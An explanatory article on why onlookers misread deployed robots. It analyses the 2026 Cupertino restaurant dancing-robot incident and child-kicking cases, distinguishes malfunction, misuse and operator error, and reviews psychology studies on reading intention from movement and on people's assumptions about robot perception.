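# Why people misread robots: unpredictable behaviour and malfunction in deployed machines

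## What does it mean for a robot to behave unpredictably?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves under computer control. The term covers humanoids, industrial arms, delivery robots and driverless cars. Factories long kept their robots behind fences, and the workers around them knew what each machine did. Robots now also work in restaurants, on pavements and at public shows, around people who lack that knowledge. When one of these robots moves in a way that nobody nearby expected, onlookers have to guess what happened, usually from the movement alone. The research field of human-robot interaction studies such encounters.

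### A dance in Cupertino

In March 2026 a video spread of a humanoid robot dancing in a Cupertino, California, branch of the Chinese hot pot chain Haidilao. The event may be older, since Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*, placed it a few weeks before 18 March. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes a two-minute clip in which the robot swings its arms and kicks its legs while customers laugh and film. The robot then gets too close to a table and its hands slap the tabletop, sending chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee tries and fails to pull it away. Two more take hold of it while its legs keep marching in place. One of the staff holds the robot by the neck while looking at her phone.

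Many viewers saw a machine out of control. Tangermann (2026) put that reading in the headline, *Robot Goes Berserk in California Restaurant, Dragged Away by Staff*. Jacobs did much the same in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, and gave the company's denial in the last line. The woman who posted the video disagreed. According to KTVU, she wrote that the robot was simply too close to the table and did not seem to be hitting it on purpose.

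Haidilao told NBC News in a statement that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control", as quoted by ThePrint. HotNews.ro's *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc*, which relays a CNBC report, adds that the movements were preprogrammed and took place in a tighter space than usual. *Dancing robot performance goes awry, sending plates and chopsticks flying* (Min, 2026) gives the fullest version of the explanation: staff had brought the robot closer to a table at a guest's request, "which is not its typical operating setting", and the limited space affected its movement.

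An employee gave the Mercury News, a local newspaper, a different explanation, calling the incident human error. The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* (2026) repeats the explanation that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space". The two accounts can both be true, since one concerns where the robot stood and the other which routine it ran, but they divide responsibility differently, and both come from inside the restaurant. They also disagree about the damage, since Tangermann wrote of smashed plates and the employee of a few spilled sauces.

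Viewers asked why the robot had no big red button to switch it off. SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts in Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026) describes a worker trying repeatedly to shut it down through an app. According to HotNews.ro, Joanna Stern, NBC News's chief technology analyst, said that such a robot should have a kill switch and that the staff did not seem to know how to use it. As reported there, this was her interpretation of the video, and the restaurant had not confirmed it.

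It is unclear which model the restaurant was using, and so what stop control the staff had. A comparable humanoid, the 1.31-metre X2 from the Chinese maker AgiBot, also plays stored performances on a command from a phone app. According to AgiBot's 2025 user manual, an operator can trigger the X2's emergency stop either by pressing three buttons at once on a handheld game controller or by tapping a button in the phone app and confirming on a second screen. Every joint then loses its force and the robot sinks to the floor. KTVU reported that the Cupertino robot froze in the middle of a dance move, which does not sound like a stop of that kind. It is closer to the X2's standing mode, a separate command that locks the joints where they are.

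### How a robot produces movement

"Preprogrammed" and "out of control" are both claims about what happens inside the machine, where the basic process is a repeating cycle. Sensors measure the surroundings and the robot's own body, such as the angle of each joint. Planning software selects the next action and where the limbs should go. A controller, the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second, then calculates how hard each motor should push. The motors move the joints, the sensors measure the result, and the cycle starts again. The standard X2 has 25 motorised joints and two computers, with one for motion and the other for conversation.

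For an elbow, the plan gives the angle the joint should have at each instant. The controller compares this with the measured angle, and the motor works to close the gap. If somebody grabs the forearm, the gap widens and a controller of this kind makes the motor push harder. AgiBot warns of something similar in the X2's balanced standing mode, where a disturbed joint resists strongly and the robot returns to its posture. The Cupertino video was captioned "Three people couldn't hold it back!" A controller that is working properly would resist in this way when someone grips a moving limb, even though the resistance looks like defiance.

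The plan can come from several sources. The simplest is a fixed script, a stored list of positions that the robot moves through in order. AgiBot offers a platform where people with no programming training can compose these scripts, and an operator then selects one in the phone app and plays it. The operator must keep people and objects at least a metre away from the robot and watch it throughout. This precaution matters because the robot can run a script without sensing its surroundings. AgiBot's standard X2 has a camera for interacting with people, but only the more elaborate Ultra version has the depth camera and laser range sensor.

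Programmers can also write rules by hand that tie a movement to a condition. For example, a delivery robot might stop whenever its sensors detect an obstacle within half a metre. On the X2, one such rule disables the preset arm gestures while the robot walks, so that they do not upset its balance.

A learned policy is a controller that engineers make by training a neural network instead of writing rules. OFweek's *Lingxi X2 Redefines Humanoid Robotics and Emotion AI*, a trade article that echoes the maker's claims, says the X2 uses a model that learned general patterns of motion from videos of people and refined them on data from real machines. Nobody can tell how such a network will behave by reading its code, so its developers find out by testing it. In a situation unlike those it was trained on (out-of-distribution), the robot can make a movement they have never seen.

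Finally there is teleoperation, in which a person at a distance controls the robot, by joystick for example.

A single robot can combine all of these. An employee might start a scripted dance from a phone while a learned balance controller adjusts the legs. The employee whom Ngo cites called the Cupertino robot remote-controlled, while the company called its movements preprogrammed. Both could be true, because a person can use a remote control to start a script. A diner sees only the limbs move, and a wave looks the same whether it comes from a stored sequence, a network responding to a face, or a hidden person with a game controller. The smoothness of the motion doesn't identify the source either, because a script can replay a graceful human dance and a person with a joystick can be clumsy.

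### Fault, error and failure

Engineers divide what most people call "going wrong" into faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is the visible departure from correct behaviour that may follow. Frijns, Hirschmanner and colleagues (2024) illustrate all three in *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot*. They had 31 people arrange tools and other small objects on a shelf in front of Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet. Pepper scanned the shelf and then reported, in speech or on the tablet, where everything was. In their example, the fault is an overexposed camera image, the error is the software not detecting a white glue bottle in that image, and the failure is Pepper presenting the participant with a record of the shelf that omits the bottle.

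The chain can stop at either step. An overexposed image does no harm if the software still finds every object in it, and a missed bottle goes unnoticed if nobody asks for the record. Across 122 scans, Pepper's software missed 63 of the 726 objects that were not completely hidden, about 9%. It never missed the multimeter, but it missed one of the two glue bottles in about one scan in six.

Participants see only the final event in a chain of causes. Frijns and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argued against classifying failures by technical cause because users do not know the cause and judge by what they can see. In Frijns and colleagues' own experiment, participants grew curious about what Pepper could do and made the arrangements harder to see how it would cope. Some of the failures that followed came from a combination of the person's curiosity, the limits of the detector and the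 layout of the shelf.

### Four events that look alike

With these terms it is possible to separate four things that a bystander could easily confuse.

A malfunction is a failure caused by a fault in the robot. If a sensor in the Cupertino robot's shoulder misreported the arm's position, or if its software dropped a stop command that had arrived correctly, the headline writers were right to call the incident a malfunction. KTVU left open whether there had been a software glitch. OECD's *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026), a machine-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents, attributes the incident to either a malfunction or improper use by the operator.

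Haidilao's account describes a robot that worked correctly but outside its intended conditions, the surroundings and uses its makers designed and tested it for. For a humanoid like the X2, a spot beside an occupied table would plainly be outside those conditions. The standard X2's arm reaches about 44 centimetres without a hand attached, and AgiBot tells users to avoid cramped or crowded places.

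By the employee's account, this was operator error, because the robot carried out the wrong command someone had given it. Boran reports in *The robot didn’t go rogue* that Haidilao also spoke of a "celebration mode". This fits the employee's description of a livelier dance, but doesn't show who chose it or whether they meant to.

Sometimes nothing has gone wrong. On the night before MWC 2026, a technology trade fair in Barcelona, an X2 performed a martial arts sequence and some hip hop for a crowd in a palace, then dropped into a full split on the marble floor. The Gadgeteer's *AGIBOT's X2 did a full split at MWC 2026* (2026) mentions a loud thud and no warning. A guest who looked up only at the thud could well have thought the robot had collapsed, but the split was very probably part of the show.

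Frijns and colleagues describe a similar, earlier scheme that classifies cases by whether the machine or the person broke the other's trust, and whether that party was supposed to act as it did. Its four types are design, system, expectation and user. In any such scheme, cases can fit more than one type. Whoever carried the Cupertino robot to the table arguably made an operator's error too, even if a guest requested it, and a critic could say that a dancing robot unable to detect a table at arm's length has a defective design.

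The public accounts of the incident are based on the clip, the company's statement and an employee's recollection. A record of the robot's commands and joint angles might settle which account is right, though more video would not. If the measured angles followed the commanded ones until a hand met the table, the arm was working. If the record showed a request for the vigorous dance, the employee's story would be much more credible.

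### Predictable to whom?

A robot's unpredictability depends as much on who is watching as on the robot, though people speak of it as a property of the machine. The person who composed the Cupertino dance could have predicted where the left hand would be forty seconds in, but a diner who had seen the robot wave and make a heart shape with its hands had good reason to expect similar gestures.

In information theory, the surprise of an event is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the observer gave it beforehand. The composer gave the swing of the arm a probability close to 1, so its surprise is close to zero. The same swing has a surprise of about ten bits for a diner who would have given it one chance in a thousand.

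So the four events differ in whom they surprise. The split in Barcelona would have surprised the guests but not the person who programmed it. When an operator presses the wrong button, the result surprises the operator as well, though a programmer who saw the press could predict it. A malfunction usually surprises the programmer too. Learned policies don't fit neatly into this order, because they can surprise their developers even when there is no identifiable defect.

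Robots that work outside their intended conditions are hard to classify, because a script can be perfectly predictable as a sequence of movements and still have consequences that no one foresaw. Predicting the flying chopsticks required knowing both where the robot's arms would go and where the tables were. The composer of a dance doesn't know where the tables are, and the waiters may never have seen the whole dance. On Haidilao's account, it is quite possible that nobody in the room knew both.

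### The kick in Xinjiang

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the abdomen during a show at an amusement venue in Xinjiang, China. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes the robot performing martial-arts movements close to children, without clear barriers. The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) identifies the move as a roundhouse kick. Both sources identify the machine as probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. The boy was not seriously injured. His mother complained that staff were slow to react, according to a Shanghai Daily post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation (2026).

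One viewer's comment in NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China* was "That robot knew exactly what it was doing." By contrast, in the subheading of *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026), engineers describe the robot as functioning "as intended". The article names no engineer and never returns to the claim, so the claim carries little weight. Prada also jokes about the robot's shame as it backs away from the boy, then adds that it felt none. The robot could have stepped back as the next move in its routine, or to regain its balance after its foot struck something.

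The most likely explanation is that the robot ran its routine as written while a child stood within reach of its leg. Kicks were part of the act, and nothing clearly kept the audience back. If so, the robot worked correctly but outside its intended conditions, and the operator error was letting children stand so close. But this is inferred from the setting. The editors of the AI Incident Database state that the cause was not established, and they list teleoperation among the systems possibly involved, so a person may have triggered the kick at that moment. A fault also remains possible. It is not known whether the robot had drifted from its starting place, as a spinning and kicking humanoid may well do, or whether any of its sensors detected the boy.

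A more serious case followed within three months. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) records that a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during another martial arts demonstration, at a science museum in Hubei province. She lost four teeth. Her family and the museum's operator reached a settlement, but this did not establish whether the robot malfunctioned.

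## How well can people read each other's intentions?

The viewer who wrote that the robot in Xinjiang knew exactly what it was doing was judging it as people judge each other, by inferring a purpose from its movements. Psychologists have tested how well people do this with each other, mostly using very simple actions such as picking up a bottle, and found that they do worse than everyday experience suggests.

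### What people have to go on

A cue is anything observable from which an onlooker infers what someone will do. Sciutti, Ansuini and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating the ability to read others’ intentions using humanoid robots*, list the setting, gaze and body movement. They point out that if someone reaches for a drawer while a closed bottle of wine stands on the table, an observer will guess that the person wants a bottle opener rather than a fork. When the setting leaves several possibilities open, the direction of a person's gaze can narrow them down. Facial expression is also a cue, since a raised arm looks quite different when the person is grinning than when they are glaring.

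People also use knowledge of things they cannot see, such as a person's reputation or the local customs. De Marco, Scalona and colleagues (2020), in *Observer-Agent Kinematic Similarity Facilitates Action Intention Decoding*, give the example of someone lifting a glass. At a party this probably means a toast, but at a restaurant table, with the glass empty, it may be a request for another drink. Someone who knew neither custom would not recognise either meaning.

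People mostly understand each other in ordinary life, but these cues arrive together, so we can't tell how much of that understanding comes from movement. To find out, experimenters have to remove the other cues by hiding the face, clearing the table, and stopping the film before the outcome is visible.

### The claim that intention is visible

*The visible face of intention* (Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues, 2014) argues that people's intentions become visible in the way they move, whereas many theories of social understanding treat intentions as hidden in the mind, so that others can only work them out by reasoning. The paper opens with an evening in Cambridge in 1946, when the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein picked up a fire-poker during an argument with Karl Popper. He was either threatening Popper or absent-mindedly emphasising a point, and the paper concludes from Popper's account that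 the way he brandished the poker revealed his intention. That account is weak evidence because Popper was the other party to the argument.

In laboratory experiments, what people intend to do with an object affects how they reach for it and grasp it. People spend longer slowing down as they reach for a disk when they are about to fit it carefully into place than when they are about to throw it. When people grasp a bottle to pour from it, their middle and ring fingers are straighter than when they mean to move it, throw it or pass it on. The object and the surroundings stay the same, so the difference must come from what the person plans to do next.

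Critics reply that the same movement can serve many purposes. Someone who raises a hand in the street may be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp. A man in a white coat who holds a scalpel to somebody's chest could be a surgeon or a murderer, and the movement might look the same either way. On this view, an observer can see what a person is doing but needs other information to know why.

Both sides could be partly right, because a purpose might change a movement measurably but too little for an onlooker to notice.

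### Drinking or pouring

In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (2016), Cavallo, Koul and colleagues tested whether movements carry information about intention before testing whether people can read it. Seventeen people reached for a glass bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a small glass. Infrared cameras tracked markers on their hands, and the researchers calculated 16 features of each reach, such as the height of the wrist, at ten moments up to the grasp. They then fitted a statistical classifier, which looks for the weighted combination of features that best separates drinking reaches from pouring reaches. It correctly sorted 92.3% of movements left out of the fitting, which showed that the reaches did contain information about intention.

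New participants then watched films of the same reaches, which stopped when the fingers touched the bottle. They answered "drink" or "pour" and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Together the answer and the rating make an eight-step scale, from certainly drinking to certainly pouring. Cavallo and colleagues moved a cut-off along this scale and calculated, at each position, what share of the pouring clips fell above it and what share of the drinking clips did so by mistake. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the viewer tells the clips apart, even if the viewer generally prefers one answer. If *r* is the viewer's rating of a clip picked at random, then

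AUC = P(*r*\_pour > *r*\_drink) + ½ P(*r*\_pour = *r*\_drink).

The score is the chance that the viewer rates a random pouring clip as more pour-like than a random drinking clip, with ties counting as half. A perfect viewer scores 1, and one who guesses scores 0.5.

Eighteen viewers watched 100 representative clips, the ones closest to the average for drinking or for pouring. Their mean AUC was 0.608, slightly but reliably better than chance (0.5). Another 17 viewers watched all 256 reaches from which those clips came, and their mean AUC was 0.531, not reliably better than chance. The second group did about as well as the first on the representative clips, so the less typical reaches explain its lower mean.

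Cavallo and colleagues also found that the height of the wrist late in the reach influenced viewers' answers most, with a low wrist making people more likely to answer "pour". The researchers then used a model of these answers to pick the 100 unused clips that it predicted people would find easiest. A further 17 viewers got 67.7% of these right, where guessing would give 50%. So people can read intention from a reach when the telling features are prominent, but even on these clips they were wrong about a third of the time.

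These results count against the critics' strongest claim, that a movement does not itself reveal the intention behind it. But the classifier only distinguished between two purposes specified in advance. Someone watching a stranger has no such list, and it is much harder to show that a reach to drink differs from every other reach a person might make.

Later work from the same group makes a stronger case for visible intention. In *Kinematic priming of action predictions*, Scaliti, Pullar and colleagues (2023) showed 20 people clips of a reach for a bottle, each followed by a photograph of someone drinking or pouring. People were asked only to classify the photograph, but they did so faster when it matched the preceding reach. They seem to have picked up the intention without being asked to look for it. When tested directly an hour later, they could read most but not all of the available information,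 relying mainly on wrist height and largely ignoring the angle of the hand. The 60 clips were again selected from a larger set, and in these the intention could be identified perfectly from the movement.

### Across the dinner table

In daily life, nobody selects the movements people see, so Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, filmed a scene closer to what a person sees from across a table. Four actors reached for one of four cups, either to drink from it or to move it elsewhere. The films showed the whole upper body, but the actors wore hats that hid their eyes, so that viewers could not infer the intention from a glance at the destination. Each of the 64 films stopped before the cup left the table.

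In the laboratory, 30 viewers had a median accuracy of 0.508. The group was just above chance on a conventional test, but the evidence was only anecdotal in a Bayesian analysis. The researchers then preregistered a larger study, publishing their plan before collecting the data. They recruited 50 people online, told them to watch the arm and hand, and analysed the answers of 49. Mean accuracy was 0.469. The data were about 25 times more probable if people could not beat chance than if they could, which is strong evidence that they cannot, at least with these films.

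Rutkowska and colleagues tested only whether viewers did better than chance, or one half, but their figures put the mean about three standard errors below that, which luck alone would rarely produce. Perhaps viewers were using some feature of the movement but reading it the wrong way round.

The two papers mostly agree, though their results seem to conflict. Cavallo and colleagues' viewers also failed when they saw the full range of reaches, and succeeded only with clips chosen for being typical or revealing. Rutkowska and colleagues make this comparison themselves, but they can't tell why their own viewers failed, because they did not measure the actors' movements. The films may have contained little information about intention, or the viewers may have missed it. The online participants may also have paid less attention than people in a laboratory would, though 80% of them answered every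 trial in time.

A more recent experiment helps explain why group averages are so close to chance. Arcuri, Ardizzi and Gallese (2025), in *Reading out bodily cues to predict interactions*, asked 40 people whether an arm was reaching for a block to put it down or to pass it to somebody. The clips were again typical ones, and the mean AUC was only about 0.54. Half of the viewers did fairly well, 13 were near chance, and the other seven consistently gave the wrong answer. Those seven had noticed a real difference between the movements, but they took fast, wide ones as a sign of passing, when people in fact reached more slowly to pass. Viewers who felt sure of their answers were not significantly more accurate.

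Arcuri and colleagues then showed the whole scene, including the face, to 40 other people. The average barely changed, although nobody now read the movements backwards. Eye-tracking showed that viewers looked at the face far more than at the hand or arm, but this didn't help them because the actors' gaze and head movements did not differ between passing and placing. Looking at the face is still a sensible habit among humans, since faces are usually informative. Gaze or expression could still be useful when it does vary with what a person intends.

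### Watching someone who moves as you do

De Marco and colleagues tested whether people read intentions better when they move in the same way as the person they are watching. They had 21 people pick up a small cylinder and put it into a large box, a small box, or the hands of a person seated beside them, who held their hands open to match the size of one of the boxes. The same people then watched an actor begin these actions, with the target hidden, and guessed where the cylinder was going. They were right 85% of the time when choosing between the two boxes, 73% between the small box and hands of the same size, and 58% between the large box and hands of the same size.

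Most of these scores are well above any in the drinking experiments, but the conditions were easier. Viewers watched a single actor, filmed from roughly their own angle, and had just performed the actions themselves. They also saw the outcome on a tenth of the trials, so they had some chance to learn this one person's habits. Rutkowska and colleagues' viewers saw four different actors and watched each film only once.

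Viewers whose own finger opening had followed the actor's more closely were better at telling the two boxes apart (a correlation of 0.65). The link was weaker for telling a box from a person's hands, and it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

De Marco and colleagues think this suggests that people understand a movement partly by matching it to how they would make it themselves. A viewer who opens their fingers wider before using a large box can recognise the same habit in someone else. If so, a shared body matters, because people have similar joints and muscles and tend to slow down for the same reasons, which is not true of a person and a robot. But the evidence is a correlation in a small group, and viewers who move typically may have had more practice at seeing typical movements. Rutkowska and colleagues looked for matching more directly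 by recording a mouth-opening muscle under the chin while people watched an actor reach for a cup. The muscle was no more active when the actor was about to drink than when the actor was about to move the cup. However, it did not respond reliably even when people saw the actor drink, so the measure may not have been sensitive enough. Ansuini and colleagues, who favour the idea of matching, concede that it is unclear how matching would work between bodies that differ.

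### What fills the gap

If movement carries so little information, people must get most of their understanding from elsewhere. *What Are They Up To?* (Chambon, Domenech and colleagues, 2011) measured how much prior knowledge contributes by making some intentions more common than others and cutting films off at different points. In one experiment, viewers judged whether a hand was about to lift, turn or move an object. In others, they identified the larger goal of a series of moves, or judged whether a player in a game was going to cooperate, which they could predict from the player's reputation. Expectations affected all of these judgements, but had more influence on those about larger goals and social intentions. A claim that someone hit a table on purpose concerns more than the path of an arm, so prior knowledge should influence it strongly.

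Context can easily outweigh movement, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an observer can tell drinking from pouring 60% of the time by movement alone. A reach that looks like drinking is then 1.5 times as likely from someone about to drink as from someone about to pour. But if the person has just filled five glasses and a sixth stands empty, the observer might put the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of pouring before seeing the reach. The reach only lowers those odds to 6 to 1.

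Context also affects people's predictions when the movement is clear. Bianco, Finisguerra and Urgesi (2024), in *Contextual Priors Shape Action Understanding before and beyond the Unfolding of Movement*, taught people to associate the colour of a plate or tablecloth with what a boy would do with an apple or a glass. Afterwards, people predicted the action better when the colour fitted it, even once the boy's grip had made his intention plain. Earlier work that Bianco and colleagues cite had found instead that viewers dropped their expectations as soon as the movement was informative enough. Large differences in movement can still outweigh context. In an experiment that Ansuini and colleagues describe, viewers judged whether a walking actor would keep walking or start to crawl, and when the position of a ball conflicted with the actor's movement, they relied on the movement.

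Because watching a film differs from dealing with a person, Keck, Sato and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions*, tracked the movements of 38 pairs playing 300 games each of rock-paper-scissors. A classifier correctly predicted a player's throw from their wrist movement 47.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. In some games, the opponent's movement pointed to one reply and a simple rule of learning from past wins and losses pointed to another. Excluding draws, players won 60.6% of these games when their choice matched the learning rule and 42.7% when it matched the movement. Keck and colleagues could only infer what players had read from the throws they chose, and opponents in a competitive game have good reason to disguise their movements.

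The everyday examples depend on people having the same needs and living by the same rules, though none of these experiments measured how much this helps. To guess that someone is looking for a bottle opener, an observer has to know that people drink wine and can't get at it through a cork. A diner who sees a waiter reach across the table expects the waiter's arm to miss the sauce, even without studying the wrist. The waiter would be embarrassed by a spill and might have to pay for it, but that gives the diner no reason to expect a robot's arm to miss the sauce.

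## Why do the same cues mislead people about robots?

A diner who sees a waiter look at a table can safely assume that the waiter knows the table is there, because people see with their eyes. A robot's designer can put its sensors anywhere, so its eyes may not contain any. The other cues can mislead for the same reason. Human movement, skill and expression are informative because they depend on what a person plans, can do and feels. In a robot, each of those connections exists only if an engineer builds it.

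### Eyes that may not see

The eyes on a robot's face can be cameras, lights or painted discs. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) discusses machines whose form suggests abilities they lack, and gives "eyes that cannot see" as an example of a feature that designers could remove. Onlookers can also underestimate what a robot can sense. A laser scanner near a robot's base may measure distances on all sides, so a robot that seems to have its back to somebody may already have detected them.

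A robot's camera usually covers a narrower view than its face suggests, even when both point the same way. People see across more than 180 degrees, whereas the camera of Pepper, the humanoid that overlooked the glue bottles, covers 54.4. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of misunderstanding that results. A robot is tidying the middle of a table when someone watching a video at one end asks it to pass a cup from the other. The cup is outside the camera's view, but participants in the group's earlier experiment assumed the robot could see it and wanted an explanation when it did not simply hand the cup over.

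In a new experiment by Wang and colleagues, 41 people aged 18 to 30 built a model aeroplane from parts and tools on a table in front of the robot Pepper. If they thought Pepper could see the next item, they asked for it; otherwise, they said they would fetch it themselves. Nobody told them whether they had guessed right. Without any help, they were right 66% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Wang and colleagues consider this result inconclusive, because the data were only about three times as probable if people could beat chance as if they could not. Yet participants rated their confidence at 5.7 out of 7 on average.

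The participants wore headsets that drew images over the real scene. When the headsets made Pepper's eyes look deeper set, so that the rims of the sockets seemed to block the view to each side, accuracy rose to 85%, although the camera had not changed. People apparently judged what the robot could see from the shape of its eyes, and they judged better when that shape suggested a field of view closer to the camera's.

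A robot's eyes can also steer people's attention. In a common experiment, a face on a screen looks left or right just before a target appears, and people respond faster if the face looked towards the target. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* (Wykowska, Chaminade and Cheng, 2016) reviews versions of this experiment with robot faces. One found the same effect as with human faces, while others found a weaker one. In another experiment, people followed a gaze only when they believed the gazer could see where the target might appear, and in a further one it mattered whether they thought the person could see through a pair of goggles. If this carries over to robots, decorative eyes will direct people's attention as long as people believe the eyes work.

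### The perceptual belief problem

A perceptual belief is what an agent takes to be around it, based on its senses or sensors. In a robot, it could be a software record that a person is standing two metres ahead. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke (2021) named the difficulty of judging which of these beliefs a robot has. People need to make that judgement to talk to a robot about objects or to predict what it will do. Someone who assumes that a delivery robot has detected them will expect it to stop when they cross its path.

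*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) describes the problem as a mismatch between the abilities a robot has and those people think it has. But people could still misread a robot whose abilities they knew. Someone could know exactly how wide Pepper's view is and still be wrong about whether it has registered the glue bottle in front of it, because its software sometimes missed that bottle.

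Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, tested 155 people with a method that psychologists had used mainly on young children. In a video, an experimenter puts a ball into one of two baskets in front of a Pepper robot. A curtain closes between the experimenter and the robot, and the experimenter silently moves the ball to the other basket. When asked where the ball is, the robot points with one of its arms. People tend to look where they expect something to happen, so an eye tracker recorded which arm each viewer glanced at before either moved. A glance towards the arm beside the first basket meant the viewer thought the robot had missed the switch.

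In practice trials without a curtain, 20 of 22 glances went to the correct arm, so viewers treated the robot as something that could see a ball and answer a question. With a blackout curtain, 11 of 13 glances went to the arm beside the old basket, so most viewers had assumed that the robot, like a person, could not see through the cloth. With a transparent shower curtain, viewers who assumed the robot had human sight should have looked at the arm beside the new basket, but four of the ten glances went to the other arm, close to an even split.

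A third version used the blackout curtain again, with baskets that made distinctive noises when someone opened them or dropped the ball in. A person would have worked out from the sounds where the ball had gone. Thellman and Ziemke report that all eight glances showed people assuming the robot had worked it out too. That is a lot to expect, because the robot would have to connect each sound with a basket and realise that it answered the question. But the results section lists these glances as going to the left arm, which under the experiment's scheme would mean people assumed the robot had not heard. The rest of the paper treats the glances as evidence that people assumed it had, so "left" is probably an error.

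Thirty people watched each version, but only 13, 10 and 8 of them made a usable glance. Those samples were large enough to detect a very lopsided result, like the one with the blackout curtain, but not a moderate preference. A four-to-six split among ten glances is compatible with a true share between about 12% and 74%, so viewers of the transparent curtain may have been uncertain, or may have leaned one way without the experiment detecting it.

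These first tests also had no right answer, because the Pepper in the videos had no working vision. They show what people assume about an unfamiliar robot, but whether the assumption is wrong depends on the robot they meet.

To see whether people could correct their predictions, the researchers made the robot do the opposite of what viewers expected. Behind the blackout curtain it pointed to the ball's true position, and behind the transparent one it pointed to the wrong basket. Over five trials, the share of glances that predicted the robot's choice was 26%, 64%, 73%, 75% and 69%. Most of the improvement came after a single demonstration. But viewers may not have revised their idea of what the robot could see, since they could have done just as well by learning that this robot always points to the ball, or never does.

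Telling people in advance what the robot could sense produced no statistically significant improvement overall. Before each video, one group read a short statement about the robot's senses, for example that it could see through things that block human sight. Their glances were right 63% of the time (24 of 38), against 44% (16 of 36) in a group that read nothing. The difference was significant only for the blackout curtain, where the statement contradicted what most people assume. The experiment recorded too few glances to show that such information is useless, and an improvement of 19 percentage points would matter in practice if a larger study confirmed it.

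### Movement without a purpose in it

Cavallo and colleagues found that people reach for a bottle slightly differently depending on whether they are going to drink or pour. The hand is already preparing for the next step. A robot's arm does not need to prepare in this way, since its software can plan the reach and the pour separately.

Many industrial arms move between two points by speeding up steadily, holding a top speed, and then slowing down steadily. If the distance is *d*, the top speed *v* and the acceleration *a*, and the arm has room to reach its top speed, the movement takes

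*T* = *d*/*v* + *v*/*a*.

A robot arm with a top speed of 10 centimetres a second and an acceleration of 50 centimetres per second squared takes 2.2 seconds to reach 20 centimetres. The formula for this time doesn't include what the arm will do when it arrives. Unlike a person, an arm controlled this way takes as long to slow down before throwing a disk as before placing it carefully, unless a programmer changes the settings.

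A robot can also appear to have a purpose that it doesn't have. Sciutti and colleagues had the child-sized humanoid iCub reproduce a recorded human reach for a bottle that the person was about to pour from. Over ten repetitions, the robot's hand followed the average human path quite accurately. An expert observer might correctly recognise the movement as a reach to pour, but the purpose was that of the person in the recording, and the robot's next command could have been anything. Policies trained on recordings of people could have the same effect, as they may pick up the look of a purposeful movement without the purpose.

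In a person, gaze, path and timing also go together, so each helps an observer interpret the others. Sciutti and colleagues point out that an experimenter can separate them on a robot, or delay one relative to another. For example, a human hand decelerates most strongly about 70 to 80% of the way through a reach, while a robot's hand can do so earlier or later. The researchers see this as a way to find out how much deviation an observer can tolerate. On a restaurant robot, the same separation can happen because nobody coordinated the head with the arm.

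### When people move like the robot

People respond to some robot movements much as they do to human ones. In motor contagion, for example, a person's own movement takes on features, such as speed, of a movement they have just watched. In *Motor Contagion during Human-Human and Human-Robot Interaction*, Bisio, Sciutti and colleagues (2014) compared 14 people who watched an iCub robot with 13 who watched a woman. A curtain hid all but the demonstrator's right arm. The demonstrator moved the arm 20 centimetres across a table at one of three speeds, either empty-handed or carrying a toy, and the participant then did the same.

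Participants moved faster after watching a fast movement and slower after a slow one, whether the arm belonged to the woman or to the robot. The researchers also varied the path, which was either smooth and curved or jerky and angular. The effect persisted when the movement was jerky, even though people often think of jerkiness as typical of robots.

Participants stopped matching the iCub's speed when its speed profile was unnatural. In this condition the robot followed a smooth curve but accelerated very briefly, held a nearly constant speed for at least a second and then stopped quickly, much like the industrial arm described above. The average slope, where 0 means no copying and 1 means perfect copying, fell from 0.24 to 0.06. Bisio and colleagues conclude that observers match a movement to those they can make themselves, and that a person can produce a jerky path but not that pattern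 of speed. They tested the unnatural profile only on the robot and only with an empty hand. The robot's average speeds also differed between the two conditions, so the speed profile may not account for all of the drop.

Wykowska and colleagues describe related experiments in which a robot's appearance mattered. People who swing an arm in one direction become less steady if they watch someone swinging an arm at right angles to theirs. Watching a humanoid robot had a smaller effect, and watching an industrial robot arm had none. The humanoid's effect disappeared when the experimenters hid its body under a cloth.

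These results don't show that people understand what a robot is about to do. People can copy someone's speed without knowing their purpose, and a slope of 0.24 indicates only modest copying. Bisio and colleagues found that contagion was stronger when the woman moved the octopus than when she moved an empty hand, but found no such increase with the robot. This difference may concern purpose, and they speculate that people attribute intentions less finely to robots.

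Sciutti and colleagues cite another experiment in which people watched an iCub carry an object towards a container. People looked at the container before the object arrived, about as early as they did when a human carried it. This anticipation is usually right when there is one object and one container. It would be less reliable with a dancing robot, whose arm may swing towards a table only because its next scripted position is there.

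People still see purpose in such movements. In experiments for a doctoral dissertation, Zerka (2023) found that people judged ambiguous accidental behaviour to be intended at least as readily in robots as in humans. Zerka suggests that they picture a robot as a deliberate, programmed machine. This inference is understandable because somebody did write the program, but the programmer may have intended the arm to swing without intending it to hit anything.

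### One skill suggests another

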